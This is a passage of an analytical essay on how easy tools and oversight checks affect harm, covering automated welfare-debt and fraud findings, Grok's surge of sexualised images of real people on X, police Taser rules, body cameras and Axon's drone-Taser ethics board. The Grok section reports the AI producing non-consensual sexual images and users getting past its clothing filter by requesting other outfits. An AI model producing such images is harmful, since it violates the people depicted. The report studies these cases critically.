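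It also suggests that a lack of human refusal was not the main cause. In the dice experiment, human agents often refused dishonest instructions, but here officers applied an unlawful rule on a large scale. They had jobs to keep, and their superiors treated the rule as lawful. Some objected, but this changed little because they had no power to stop a debt. One told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts, and according to the summary of her account, staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already supplied.

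The effect of distance is harder to assess. Officers had less contact with recipients than before, and may have found it easier to ignore how the letters affected people. But the department reduced that contact to save money, so the counts can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of lower costs.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The US state of Michigan made a similar mistake at about the same time. Its automated unemployment insurance system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93 percent of those it reviewed were wrong. Government Technology reports that about 20,000 people were falsely accused while the system ran without human backup.

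The state also reviewed about 28,000 fraud findings in which staff had played some part. It had overturned 47.5 percent of the first 14,454, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72 percent of these reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, much as the Australians averaged them over a year.

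Findings that involved staff were therefore wrong about half as often, although they may also have been easier cases. The reversal rate somewhat overstates the errors, because the agency cleared people in the averaging cases unless an employer supplied weekly wages, and many employers didn't. But even with staff involved, the error rate was far too high for accusations of fraud. As in Australia, a bad rule caused much of the harm, whether a person or a computer applied it. These figures measure accuracy, not how much automation increased the number of accusations.

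### The surge on X

Making a fake sexual image of a real person used to take four steps, according to Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou's *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026): find a suitable tool, upload a picture of the victim, generate the fake in private, and post it somewhere else. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, combined all four. A user could reply to a photograph on X and ask Grok, for example, to put the woman in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly under the original. Using Grok this way was free up to a daily limit, and AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) notes that simple requests worked without tricks to get around safeguards.

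On 31 December 2025, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. According to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before this and over 4.4 million in the nine days after. That is a fourteenfold increase. The totals come from a company that collects posts on X. To estimate how many images were sexual, the reporters ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 percent, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

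The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a different method and got a higher figure, 3 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classified 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. It then applied that share to a total of 4.6 million images over about 11 days. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in all. The group counted men and children as well as women, and its definition included anyone in swimwear. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, it did not look at the requests or the original photographs, or try to establish consent. Some of the 3 million may therefore show people who asked for the picture themselves, or people who don't exist. Even so, hundreds of thousands of non-consensual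 images seems a cautious estimate, given how many of the requests were replies to other people's photographs.

### Added use, and why it grew so fast

It is hard to think of a worse act that these images replaced. Some users might otherwise have used a website that removes clothes from photographs, but that would be the same kind of abuse. The known alternatives also look too small to account for the surge on X. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work than a still image, and private use of other tools is uncounted, but most of the surge was very probably use that would not otherwise have happened.

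Better detection doesn't explain the fourteenfold rise in Grok's images, because the counts before and after come from the same data source. They include all images, so they don't depend on a definition of sexual content. Public posting does exaggerate the contrast with earlier tools, because researchers could count Grok's images but not those people made on their own computers.

Novelty explains the surge better than price does. The price did not fall on 31 December, and users had been asking Grok to undress people throughout that month. But the owner of the site had now shown millions of people what the tool could do and made it look like a joke, which may have made joining in feel less wrong. AI Forensics sampled 20,000 images made between 25 December and 1 January and found that 53 percent already showed people in minimal attire. So the surge seems to have come mainly from more people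 making images, rather than from a change in the kind of image they asked for.

Still, far fewer people would have imitated Musk's post if each image had required an hour's work with editing software. But Grok had made such images nearly as easy to produce a week earlier, so people can leave an easy way to do harm largely unused until something draws their attention to it.

Distance explains little, because someone who used editing software in 2015 was just as far from the victim and just as safe. The difference was that users now had to do very little and were rarely refused. People without editing skills used to need an app built for the purpose or a willing stranger on a forum. Strangers on some forums were eager to help, so human refusal was never much of an obstacle for people who knew where to ask. It may have held back ordinary users of X, who would have had to explain to someone what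 they wanted and why. Being seen did not deter them much, since they posted their requests where anyone could read them.

### Whether the images decreased

X restricted the tool in two steps. Around 9 January it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The following week it said it would no longer let anyone, including subscribers, use the account to produce "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", DW reports. Neither step closed Grok's separate app and website.

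Conger and colleagues report that the payment rule then significantly reduced the number of public images, though they give no figure. According to AI Forensics, verified users had made 22 percent of the images before the rule and nearly all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody new had signed up, the total would have dropped by 78 percent. The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half to below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. Under the same assumptions, the number of such images would have fallen by about 96 percent from its late December level.

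Charging for the tool could explain the fall in the total, but it would not obviously change what the remaining users asked for. AI Forensics thinks X had added safeguards by then. If so, the tool's refusals caused at least part of the fall. Some of it probably also came from users getting bored, as happens with most crazes. No comparable site kept the tool free and unfiltered, so we can't know how long the surge would have lasted.

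The best later measurement comes from Fontana and colleagues, who collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They were able to analyse 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexual images of real people that a user had explicitly requested. A researcher read all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of those analysed. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the figure to 2.94 percent.

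| Who counted | When | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to about 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | Images of people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
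| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations with a requested sexual image of a real person | About 3% |

Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where a user had explicitly asked for a sexual image of a real person. Many pictures in the January samples would have failed that test, so the table doesn't show a fall from 65 percent to 3. The researchers have no data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the abuse rose or fell. Only the two AI Forensics figures in the table are comparable, and they end in mid-January.

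The 3 percent may also be too low. The researchers checked for missed cases in only 100 of the conversations the model had labelled as harmless. If one in every hundred such conversations was a missed case, the full set would contain about 470 more cases, and the rate would be 4 percent.

Their data do show that a good deal of abuse continued under the restrictions throughout the five weeks, and on one day it exceeded 6 percent of image conversations. About 81 percent of the people targeted appeared to be women. Most of the 839 users behind the confirmed cases appeared only once, but 170 repeat users accounted for more than half of the cases, and nine of them for about a fifth. Curiosity explains these repeated requests much less well than it explains the crowd in January, and a subscription fee evidently didn't deter the repeat users.

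The requests also suggest that users got round the rule by asking for other kinds of clothing. Only 5.2 percent were for a bikini or other swimwear, the clothing that X had singled out. More than half were for some sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit, and 15 percent were for a different material or transparent cloth. Conger and colleagues had noticed in January that Grok had largely stopped producing bikinis but would still put women in leotards.

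By the middle of the year, researchers told WIRED they thought the filters had reduced such images of real people on X, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter moderation, which is some evidence that it worked.

### Whether the abuse moved elsewhere

A fall in sexualised images on X doesn't mean that fewer were made overall. AI Forensics reported that on 20 January Grok could still generate sexualised images of people. It analysed 2,000 conversations with the chatbot and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, which was far more explicit than most of what Grok had posted on X. An image made in private may do less harm than one posted under the victim's photograph, at least until somebody shares it. Some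 users may therefore have switched to a less public form of abuse, but nobody has counted how many.

An earlier shutdown is better evidence of what happens when one source closes. In late April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. MrDeepfakes closed within a week, after a service provider dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other sites that hosted sexual deepfakes. They used the amount of other pornography on each site to predict how many deepfakes people would have posted without either event, and compared this with the number posted up to the end of September.

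Posts and requests rose above the prediction on all three sites, and none showed a lasting fall. Some sites also gained new contributors. Much of the increase may have come from people who moved from MrDeepfakes after it closed. The study doesn't subtract the activity lost there, so it can't show whether the total rose. On one site the rise began before either event. AI image tools were also improving all year, which would have increased the number of fakes but not of other pornography, so the prediction may have been too low. The results still suggest that a new law and the loss of one large forum were not enough to suppress the abuse.

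*It Takes a Forum* (2026), which looks at the forums where people make these images, similarly concludes that action by platforms can work, but that users move to the sites that moderate least when enforcement is uneven.

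## Which rules brought police use of force down?

Police officers can't switch tools as easily as people who make sexual images can, because officers carry the weapons their department issues and can lose their jobs for misusing them. That makes policing one of the likelier places for rules to limit an easy kind of force. Chicago's patrol officers halved their Taser use after retraining in 2012, but the department changed the weapon at the same time, so the case doesn't show whether the retraining caused the drop. Courts, police chiefs and oversight agencies have tried other checks, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

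In Ba and Grogger's model of the officer's choice, a check reduces force if it makes force more burdensome for the officer than talking or waiting, or if it removes the option of force. How well the added burden works depends largely on whether officers think about it when deciding what to do, or only when filling out a form afterwards.

### A court limit on Tasers

The best-documented legal limit comes from the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. In *Estate of Armstrong Ex Rel. Armstrong v. Village of Pinehurst*, Judge Thacker (2016) wrote for the majority that police may use a Taser only when there is an immediate danger and a shock is likely to end it, and that resisting an officer isn't enough by itself.

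Ronald Armstrong, who had bipolar disorder and paranoid schizophrenia, left a hospital in Pinehurst, North Carolina, in April 2011. A doctor judged him a danger to himself but not to others, and signed papers ordering his return. Three police officers talked with him at the roadside while they waited for the papers, and he ate grass and put out cigarettes on his tongue. When the papers were ready, the officers closed in, and he sat down and wrapped his arms and legs around the post of a stop sign. About 30 seconds later, a lieutenant told an officer to get his Taser ready. The officer pressed the Taser against Armstrong five times in two minutes, but Armstrong resisted more. Two hospital guards then helped the police pull him off the post. The officers handcuffed him, shackled his legs and left him face down, and he stopped breathing and died.

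American courts judge police force partly by the seriousness of the suspected crime, the danger the person poses, and whether the person is resisting or fleeing. Some courts had let officers use a Taser on anyone who actively resisted arrest. Thacker treated resistance and danger as separate questions. In an earlier Fourth Circuit case that she cites, the judges accepted the first three Taser shocks given to a man who was advancing on officers with a baseball bat. They did not accept seven more that an officer gave after the man had lost the bat and several other officers had him on the ground.

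Armstrong's estate still lost because of qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier law made it clear that their conduct was unlawful. Thacker found that the law had not been clear in 2011. Courts can grant immunity without deciding whether the force was lawful, but that leaves the law just as unclear for the next officer. Thacker first ruled that the force was unlawful and warned officers that they were now "on notice", so an officer who shocked another man clinging to a post could expect to lose. Judge Wilkinson agreed about immunity but thought the court didn't need to rule on the force, according to Welty's *Fourth Circuit Issues a Major Opinion on the Use of Tasers*. He doubted that general phrases about safety threats would help officers much, since every encounter is different.

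The ruling therefore raised the penalty officers could expect for a shock in the least dangerous encounters, such as with the man who won't leave the doorway, but not for shocking the man advancing with a knife. In principle, a limit like this should prevent shocks that add to the total use of force and keep those that replace gunfire.

Taser use fell in the year after the ruling. Insurance Journal's *How Civil Immunity Lawsuit Led to Limits on Taser Use*, a reprinted Reuters report, lists drops of 95 percent in Norfolk, 65 percent in Virginia Beach, 60 percent in Greensboro, 55 percent in Charleston, 52 percent in Huntington and 47 percent in Baltimore. Reuters also found that at least eight major cities in the five states had tightened their policies.

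These are selected cities, and Reuters did not compare them with similar cities in other states, where Taser use may also have been falling. A lawyer for the Charlotte police told Reuters that the department had come to see the weapon as riskier because more people had died after shocks, which could have happened without the ruling. Still, it is unlikely that six cities in one court's territory all cut their use by about half or more in the same year for unrelated reasons. Charlotte could help test whether the ruling caused the drop. Welty notes that its policy already limited Tasers to imminent physical threats, so the ruling should have changed much less there than in Norfolk.

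### What officers did instead

Boehme, Martin and Kaminski (2022), in *Evaluating the 4th Circuit's decision to limit officer use of Tasers*, tested whether officers used other kinds of force more after the ruling. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a change and tests whether later figures depart from it. After the ruling, officers fired Tasers significantly less and also threatened people with them less. They threatened people with guns more, but injuries to suspects fell significantly.

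The fall in suspects' injuries counts against the substitution view. Police officers had told Welty they feared that colleagues would go back to wrestling people, and that more people would get hurt. If officers had mostly fought the suspects they would otherwise have shocked, injuries should not have fallen. But the police may have counted dart punctures as injuries, in which case the drop in shocks would itself explain some of the fall.

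The rise in gun threats supports the substitution view. An officer who used to aim a Taser's red dot at someone's chest may now draw a pistol, which is a worse threat and makes a fatal mistake more likely. Boehme and colleagues couldn't test whether officers also fired their guns more, or used more pepper spray and batons, because these were too rare to analyse. Their time series was also short and had no comparison group, so anything else that changed in early 2016 could have affected the results.

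Taser's manufacturer predicted that the ruling could lead to more fatal shootings in the region. Monroe, Hatz and Eck found a link between stricter appeals courts and fatal police shootings, which gives this some support. Thacker's rule allows a Taser in just the kind of encounter where an officer might otherwise shoot, so it shouldn't increase shootings if officers apply it as written. The most likely explanation for the link is that officers overreact to a vague rule. Many of those who wrote to Welty thought "immediate danger" was unclear. An officer who isn't sure what it covers may stop using the Taser altogether, or a cautious department may discourage it in cases the court would accept. Norfolk's 95 percent fall in Taser use looks more like officers giving up the weapon than saving it for dangerous cases.

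Thacker pointed out that the police did not need the Taser in Armstrong's case, because the shocks failed and five people pulling together succeeded. But an officer alone with a man who won't let go of a post would have to wait for help, which is roughly what Welty advises in saying to give nonviolent resistance some time. So the rule reduces shocks partly by making officers take the time that the Taser used to save.

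Legal limits that develop through lawsuits are also slow, because people have to be hurt and their families have to find a lawyer first. Armstrong died in 2011, the ruling came almost five years later, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the village's appeal in October 2016. By then, American police had been using Tasers widely for more than a decade. Reuters examined 442 wrongful-death lawsuits involving the weapon, and the National Institute of Justice reports that settlements and judgments came to $172 million.

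### Strict policies and weak enforcement

A police department can restrict its officers without waiting for a judge. *The influence of agency policies on conducted energy device use* (Ferdik, Sevigny and colleagues, 2014) compared a nationally representative sample of American police agencies. Those with looser Taser policies used Tasers more and had fewer fatal shootings. Ferdik and colleagues warn that their design can't show that the policies caused these differences. For example, a department whose officers liked the Taser may have written a loose policy to suit them. They still think departments should at least consider loosening their rules.

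Their two findings are compatible if, under a loose Taser policy, officers use some shocks in place of gunfire and many more in place of talk or a firm grip. A study by Rockwell and colleagues supports the second part. *Examining the Impact of Police Use of Force Policy Characteristics* (Shelfer, 2024) reports that the study suggests relaxing a Taser policy contributed to a rise in all kinds of less-lethal force. Tightening the policy may therefore reduce the number of people officers hurt but increase the number they kill.

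Shelfer's own results seem to show that written policy makes no difference. For a doctoral dissertation, Shelfer gathered the policies and force figures of 114 large city police departments and tested eight rules recommended by the #8CantWait campaign, including a ban on chokeholds, a duty to stop colleagues who use excessive force, and a requirement to calm situations down where possible. Departments with more of these rules did not use less force. In a smaller group of 42 departments with data on injuries and deaths, the rules had no detectable effect on those either.

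Ferdik and Shelfer could both be right, because they studied different rules and different outcomes. None of the eight rules is mainly about Tasers, and several concern rare events such as shooting at a moving car. Shelfer counted all force in one total, from a painful grip to a shooting, so replacing a gunshot with a Taser shock would not lower the count.

Even a very effective Taser policy could be undetectable in such a total. In Chicago after 2012, about a tenth of patrol officers' force incidents involved a Taser. Suppose a department with the same share records 1,000 force incidents a year, 100 of them with Tasers, and a strict policy then halves Taser use. If officers use their hands instead in half of those 50 incidents and no force in the rest, the total falls by 25, or 2.5 percent. The change would be obvious in a count of Taser uses, but it would almost certainly not show up in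 a comparison of total force across 114 cities, each with its own crime and its own definitions. Shelfer says the sample could reveal only large effects.

Better record-keeping can also hide a fall in the use of force. In Shelfer's simplest comparisons, departments that required reports on threats of force recorded higher rates of force than those that didn't, even though the rates excluded threats. The most likely reason is that these departments counted everything more thoroughly.

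Shelfer had no data on whether anyone enforced the rules, and Philadelphia's history suggests that enforcement could matter a lot. Its police department had let officers shoot any fleeing felon, but in 1973 it restricted deadly force to immediate defence of life. Police shootings went up. The mayor, Frank Rizzo, described his approach to policing as "bust their heads". The department dropped the policy a year later, and shootings rose again. After Rizzo retired, a reforming commissioner brought back the same policy, and shootings fell and stayed down through the 1980s.

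The commissioner might have reduced shootings without the written policy, so Philadelphia is better evidence that a policy can fail than that one can succeed. In New York, the police tightened their rules on shooting in 1972 and set up a system to review each shooting. Officers then fired fewer warning shots and shot at fewer fleeing suspects, and fewer people were hurt or killed. Officers' own injuries and deaths did not rise. Researchers found similar falls in Kansas City and Dallas. These are before-and-after comparisons, but one unusual year can't explain why several cities that changed their rules in different years got much the same result.

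From 2002 to 2015, Chicago police officers were under written orders to get out of the way of an oncoming car if the car was the only threat, but the department did not enforce this policy. A 2017 U.S. Department of Justice report on the city's police describes an off-duty officer who had a driver's car pinned between his own car and a tree. The officer walked in front of the pinned car and fired twice through the windshield. He said he had heard the engine revving. Investigators never asked why he had stood in front of the car, and they found the shooting justified.

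Chicago's Taser policy was loose, and officers still broke it. It allowed them to shock anyone who moved to avoid their grip, however minor the offence. One man suspected of petty shoplifting ran away, fell when an officer shocked him, hit his head and died. In another case, officers used a Taser on a woman in a mental health crisis who had only stiffened and ignored commands. They recorded her resistance as passive, which the policy did not accept as a reason to use a Taser.

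Training may help officers follow a policy out of habit. Shelfer cites a randomized trial by Engel and colleagues in which officers learned to calm confrontations. Force incidents and injuries to citizens each fell by more than a quarter, and injuries to officers fell by 36 percent. This is stronger evidence than any of the policy comparisons because the researchers randomized the order in which officers were trained. The trial also suggests that talking more need not endanger officers, and danger to officers is the usual objection to stricter rules.

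The wording of American policies has changed quickly. *Police Use of Force Policies Across America* (Sutton and Dahir, 2025) examined the rules in the 100 largest cities. The share that ban chokeholds rose from 22 percent in 2015–16 to 92 percent, and 79 percent now require officers to try to calm a situation before using force. Sutton and Dahir say that good policies can't make up for poor training or accountability. In 2025 the Justice Department, an outside enforcer, announced that it would withdraw its findings of constitutional violations by police in Minneapolis, Louisville and several other places, and close its investigations there.

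### Reports and reviews that couldn't keep up

Taser use surged in Chicago after patrol officers got the weapons in March 2010, even though the city already had the kind of reporting and review rules that reformers often ask for. An officer who fired a Taser had to file a report, and a supervisor had to approve it. City law also required an outside body, the Independent Police Review Authority, to investigate every discharge that could hit someone, even if nobody complained, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Regarding Use of Force Reporting* (2016).

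CBS News' *Chicago Police Increasing Use Of Tasers* reports that officers used Tasers on almost 700 people in a year, up from fewer than 200 the year before. The Review Authority called the extra work "overwhelming", according to The Gazette's *Chicago Police* (2010), and announced that it would no longer investigate every case. It would still investigate allegations of misconduct, serious injuries and deaths, and shocks to children and old people, while an employee would screen the rest.

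An officer deciding whether to fire has reason to care about a review only if it might lead to trouble:

*expected sanction = chance of a real review × chance the reviewer finds fault × penalty*

An agency that can fully investigate 200 cases a year can investigate every Taser use if officers use Tasers 200 times. If they use them 700 times, it can investigate fewer than three in ten, and the expected sanction for each use falls by more than two-thirds. A check that takes hours of human work for every use is therefore weakest when a new tool makes force easier to use. The weaker review can't have started Chicago's surge, because it came months after the surge began, but it may have helped the surge last until 2012.

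The Review Authority could reasonably argue that full investigations would be a poor use of its staff, because very few of the discharges had led to a complaint or looked like a violation of policy. But there were few violations partly because the policy allowed so much. Even a thorough investigation will clear an officer if the policy permits the shock.

The supervisors' approval was also a weak check, at least by the time the Justice Department examined it in 2015 and 2016. The form let officers tick a box to say they had used a Taser, without explaining how or why. Officers described resistance in stock phrases such as "actively resisted", and supervisors generally approved the force without asking for more detail. The Justice Department concluded that some officers used the Taser as "a tool of convenience". This doesn't prove that supervisors were equally careless in 2010, but it shows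 that a department can require a report and an approval for every use and learn almost nothing from them.

The public also lacked accurate figures on police use of force. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that before 2015, the Review Authority's published figures did not match the real number of incidents for any type of weapon.

The Chicago Police Department has since drafted a much more demanding procedure. A supervisor, if possible one who outranks the officer, must come to the scene of each discharge, take the Taser and have its data downloaded. The Taser's log shows how often the officer fired it, so the officer can't leave a shock out of the report without somebody noticing. A supervisor's visit also takes more of the officer's time than a form does, and is more embarrassing. But each discharge requires a supervisor, so another surge in Taser use could strain the supply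 of supervisors too.

### Reporting a gun that nobody fired

Most reporting rules apply after an officer has hurt someone. Some departments also require a report when an officer points a gun at a person and doesn't fire. As early as the late 1840s, when London's police gave some officers cutlasses for night patrols, an officer could lose his job just for drawing one without good reason.

In *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force*, Jennings and Rubado tested whether such a rule is linked to fewer deaths. They used records of 5,141 fatal police shootings between 2000 and 2015 to estimate death rates for more than 1,100 city and county departments, and compared these rates with a 2013 survey of the departments' policies. About 46 percent of the departments required the report, and they had significantly lower rates of gun deaths. No other policy the study examined made a significant difference.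 In an article for Good Authority, Jennings and Rubado estimate that the rule would have saved at least 40 lives in the ten departments with the highest death rates.

The researchers suggest two reasons. Officers may see the rule as a sign that their chief is serious about avoiding force, or they may hesitate at the thought of the paperwork. Because hesitation could be dangerous, the researchers also checked deaths among police officers and found no link with the rule.

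Jennings and Rubado say they have not shown that the rule caused the lower death rates, and that the departments most committed to good practice may be the ones that adopt it. The survey recorded policies in 2013, but the data on deaths go back to 2000. Police they interviewed in Norwich, Connecticut, brought in the rule around 2009, so more than half of the study period came before it. If many departments did the same, the rule can't have caused some of the low death rates. And when researchers test several policies at once, one may stand out by chance.

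John Shjarback and colleagues fill part of this gap with a study of police shootings in Dallas over 16 years, during which the department began to require officers to report pointing their guns. According to Shelfer's summary, shootings fell after the change, as did the share in which an officer had mistaken a harmless object for a weapon. Grits for Breakfast's *Why the #txlege should add point-and-report to statewide police shooting data* (2021) quotes the researchers' explanation that an officer who hasn't yet drawn has more time to see what the person is holding and more ways to end the encounter peacefully. The fall in the share of shootings over harmless objects fits this explanation.

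The Dallas study had no comparison city, and the city's police had already changed their rules on shooting before. But shootings there fell after the rule took effect, and Jennings and Rubado show the same pattern across many places. Because the two studies have different weaknesses, together they provide reasonable evidence for the rule. It would also suit departments that restrict Tasers, since it adds paperwork when officers threaten people with guns, which they did more often after the Armstrong ruling. Chicago has separate rules on pointing firearms, but under its draft Taser order, they don't apply to pointing a Taser.

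### Cameras that officers can't leave off

Officers write their own reports, and supervisors can easily miss a false one. In one case in the Justice Department's report, a Chicago officer breaking up a party grabbed a man by the shirt and hit him on the head with a baton. He wrote that the man had tried to punch him. A supervisor approved the force, and the man pleaded guilty to resisting arrest. Then a phone video surfaced that contradicted the officer, who lost his police powers and faced criminal charges. In the formula, a camera greatly increases the chance that a reviewer finds fault when the officer did something wrong.

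Barak Ariel, who led the London Taser trial, also led a 2016 analysis of ten randomized trials of body cameras. He and his colleagues found that force fell when officers had to record every encounter and did so, but rose when they chose when to switch the camera on. Officers who control the camera can leave out whatever might cause trouble, so they have little to fear from it. Switching it on halfway through an argument might also anger the other person.

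The trials randomly assigned cameras, but not whether officers followed the recording rule. Officers who followed it may have been more careful and worked in better-run departments, so they might have used less force anyway. Officers who had discretion over recording may have turned their cameras on only when a fight seemed likely. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence than a randomized one, but it is still a good reason to make recording compulsory.

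Someone also has to watch the camera recordings. The Justice Department recommended that Chicago's supervisors review videos routinely and at random. Random checks suit a weapon that is easy to use better than full investigations do, because a supervisor can keep watching 50 recordings a month however many are made. The chance that any one recording is reviewed still falls as use rises, but no officer can be sure that a particular encounter will go unreviewed.

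### Before the decision or after it

By how well the evidence shows that they reduced force, the checks rank roughly like this:

| Check | Evidence | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Court limit on Tasers | Large falls in six cities within a year, and a time series with the same result; no comparison states | Beforehand, because officers and departments fear losing lawsuits |
| Compulsory body-camera recording | Ten randomized trials, though officers' compliance was not random | Beforehand, if officers expect someone to watch |
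| Strict written policy | Repeated falls in police shootings after cities changed their rules; one clear failure in Philadelphia | Beforehand, where chiefs enforce it |
| Reports on pointed guns | Fewer deaths across many departments, and fewer shootings in Dallas | Probably beforehand, since an officer can avoid the report by not drawing |
| Routine force reports and supervisor approval | Taser use surged in Chicago despite both | Mostly afterwards, as a record |

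The court limit on Taser use ranks first among these rules because it reduced that use so sharply, but it also has the most worrying evidence that officers switched to guns. If the aim were only to reduce deaths, enforced limits on shooting would rank first.

The last two rows both involve filling in a form, so paperwork alone doesn't explain why one seems to deter and the other didn't. The difference may be what the officer gives up by avoiding the form. An officer who leaves a gun holstered often loses nothing, because most of the people at whom officers point guns were never going to attack. An officer who keeps a Taser holstered may face a long argument or a fight, and ticking a few boxes is easier than either. A report can change a decision only when the options are otherwise nearly equal. In the invented example, the paperwork kept the officer talking to the man in the doorway but didn't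 change how the officer responded to the man with raised fists.

Some limits don't depend on how the officer weighs the choice to use force. Chicago's draft order bans drive stuns, the use that preceded Armstrong's death, and states that the department's current Tasers can't perform them. Because the weapon can't give a drive stun, the limit doesn't require a supervisor's review and can't weaken when Taser use surges. A remote weapon that stays locked until a supervisor releases it would work similarly, except that the supervisor could still release it too readily.

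## Which checks could restrain AI-assisted force?

Axon's ethics board designed a lock of this kind for a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. Axon created the board to advise it on police technology that uses AI, and in 2021 it told the 12 members about the weapon, called ION. They spent more than a year on it, drew up a long list of safeguards, and then voted against even a trial. Most of them doubted that anyone would enforce the safeguards, and the same doubt applies to most of the checks people now propose for AI-assisted force.

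### A Taser on a drone

Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023) explain in *Axon's Project ION* that the board judged only the use its members found most persuasive, which was sending a drone with a Taser to confront an armed person. Officers often can't get close enough to an armed person to use a Taser themselves. The model of the time reached at most 25 feet, and officers usually had to be closer to hit reliably, so they might use a gun instead. With the drone, an officer could stay back without shooting anyone. Several members thought that other uses, such as controlling protests or patrolling the border, did not deserve consideration.

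Under the board's plan, the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it complied with the law and the department's policy. If the policy allowed ION only against armed people, the supervisor would first have to confirm that the person was armed. The officer flying the drone would have to be at the scene and, unless it was too dangerous, able to see both the drone and the suspect. The drone would record video of the whole incident, even if it never fired. The department would have each use investigated and would publish a report on it. Axon would vet its customers and withdraw the weapon from any that abused it. The board discussed selling ION as a service, so that Axon could simply cut off a department's access.

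The board also wanted each department to forbid any use that its policy did not expressly allow. A person had to decide on each shot, so operators could not give the drone a standing instruction, such as to fire at anyone holding a gun. All but one member thought elected lawmakers should have to authorise the weapon before a department could use it.

In May 2022, according to the Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION*, the board voted eight to four against a pilot. The members voted on the assumption that Axon would adopt every safeguard.

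The four who wanted a pilot noted that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. They thought a remote Taser could greatly reduce that number, and that the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities. According to The Markup, Axon later estimated that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 percent of fatal shootings, but it did not share its analysis. The figure probably overstates the benefit, because a drone would have to be nearby and in the air before the officer felt compelled to shoot.

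The other eight took the possible benefit seriously but did not believe the safeguards would hold. Officers already used Tasers in ways their departments prohibited. Qualified immunity protected many officers from lawsuits, and their employers almost always paid when someone did win. The board had also designed the pilot for an ideal department, while the United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality. Vetting the agencies would not be enough either, because officers move between them. Friedman and colleagues cite a study of Florida which found that just under 1,100 previously fired officers were working for police agencies in the state in an average year.

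These are mostly objections to selling the weapon widely, and a small pilot could have shown whether the drone replaced gunfire or led to additional shocks. The board had also asked about this. Axon paid for a review of whether ordinary Tasers increase the use of force. The review included the Chicago, Las Vegas and London studies and described the evidence as mixed. But a pilot in a few excellent departments would have revealed little about how other departments would use the drone, and a good result would have made it harder for Axon to refuse to sell it to them.

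The board did not resolve one legal problem. American courts judge police force partly by the danger to officers, and an officer who sends a drone may be in no danger at all. That should make force harder to justify, so an ordinary Taser policy may be too permissive for a drone. In the War Powers case, the Obama administration had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the safety of its own forces. The board agreed only that officers should first try to calm the situation unless the suspect was an imminent threat to others.

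Less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it would develop the drone to stop mass shootings in schools and other public places, a use the board had never evaluated. A remote operator would fly it, although the board had required an officer to be present. Nine of the 12 members resigned. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) says that they had always known their role was advisory, but that Axon had broken a commitment to consult them. They also thought the drone had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings, because attackers often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and a drone can't open a door.

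The resignations had some effect. Axon paused the project and had no such weapon for sale in 2023. But the board members could use this check only once, and The Markup reports that an Axon vice president leads the council that replaced the board. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine members who resigned, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop."

### Pepper drones in schools

Four years later, another company, Mithril Defense of Austin, Texas, put remote weapons in schools through a service called Campus Guardian Angel. Its small drones can flash lights, sound sirens, spray pepper gel and ram a person at 60 miles an hour. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) lists at least nine schools due to have them in the 2026–27 school year (three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado). Deltona High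 School in Florida was the first. The company told AFP that people, not AI, fly the drones, according to Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026). The drones are therefore an example of remote force, and any lessons for AI are indirect.

| | What Axon's board required for ION | School pepper drones |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises force | A supervisor, before the weapon unlocks | Accounts differ: a sworn school officer, or the company's command centre |
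| Where the operator is | At the scene | Austin, Texas |
| What gets reported | Video of the whole incident and a public report on each use | Florida plans to track violent incidents, response times and whether people feel safer |
| Use on a real suspect | None, because no pilot took place | No known case |

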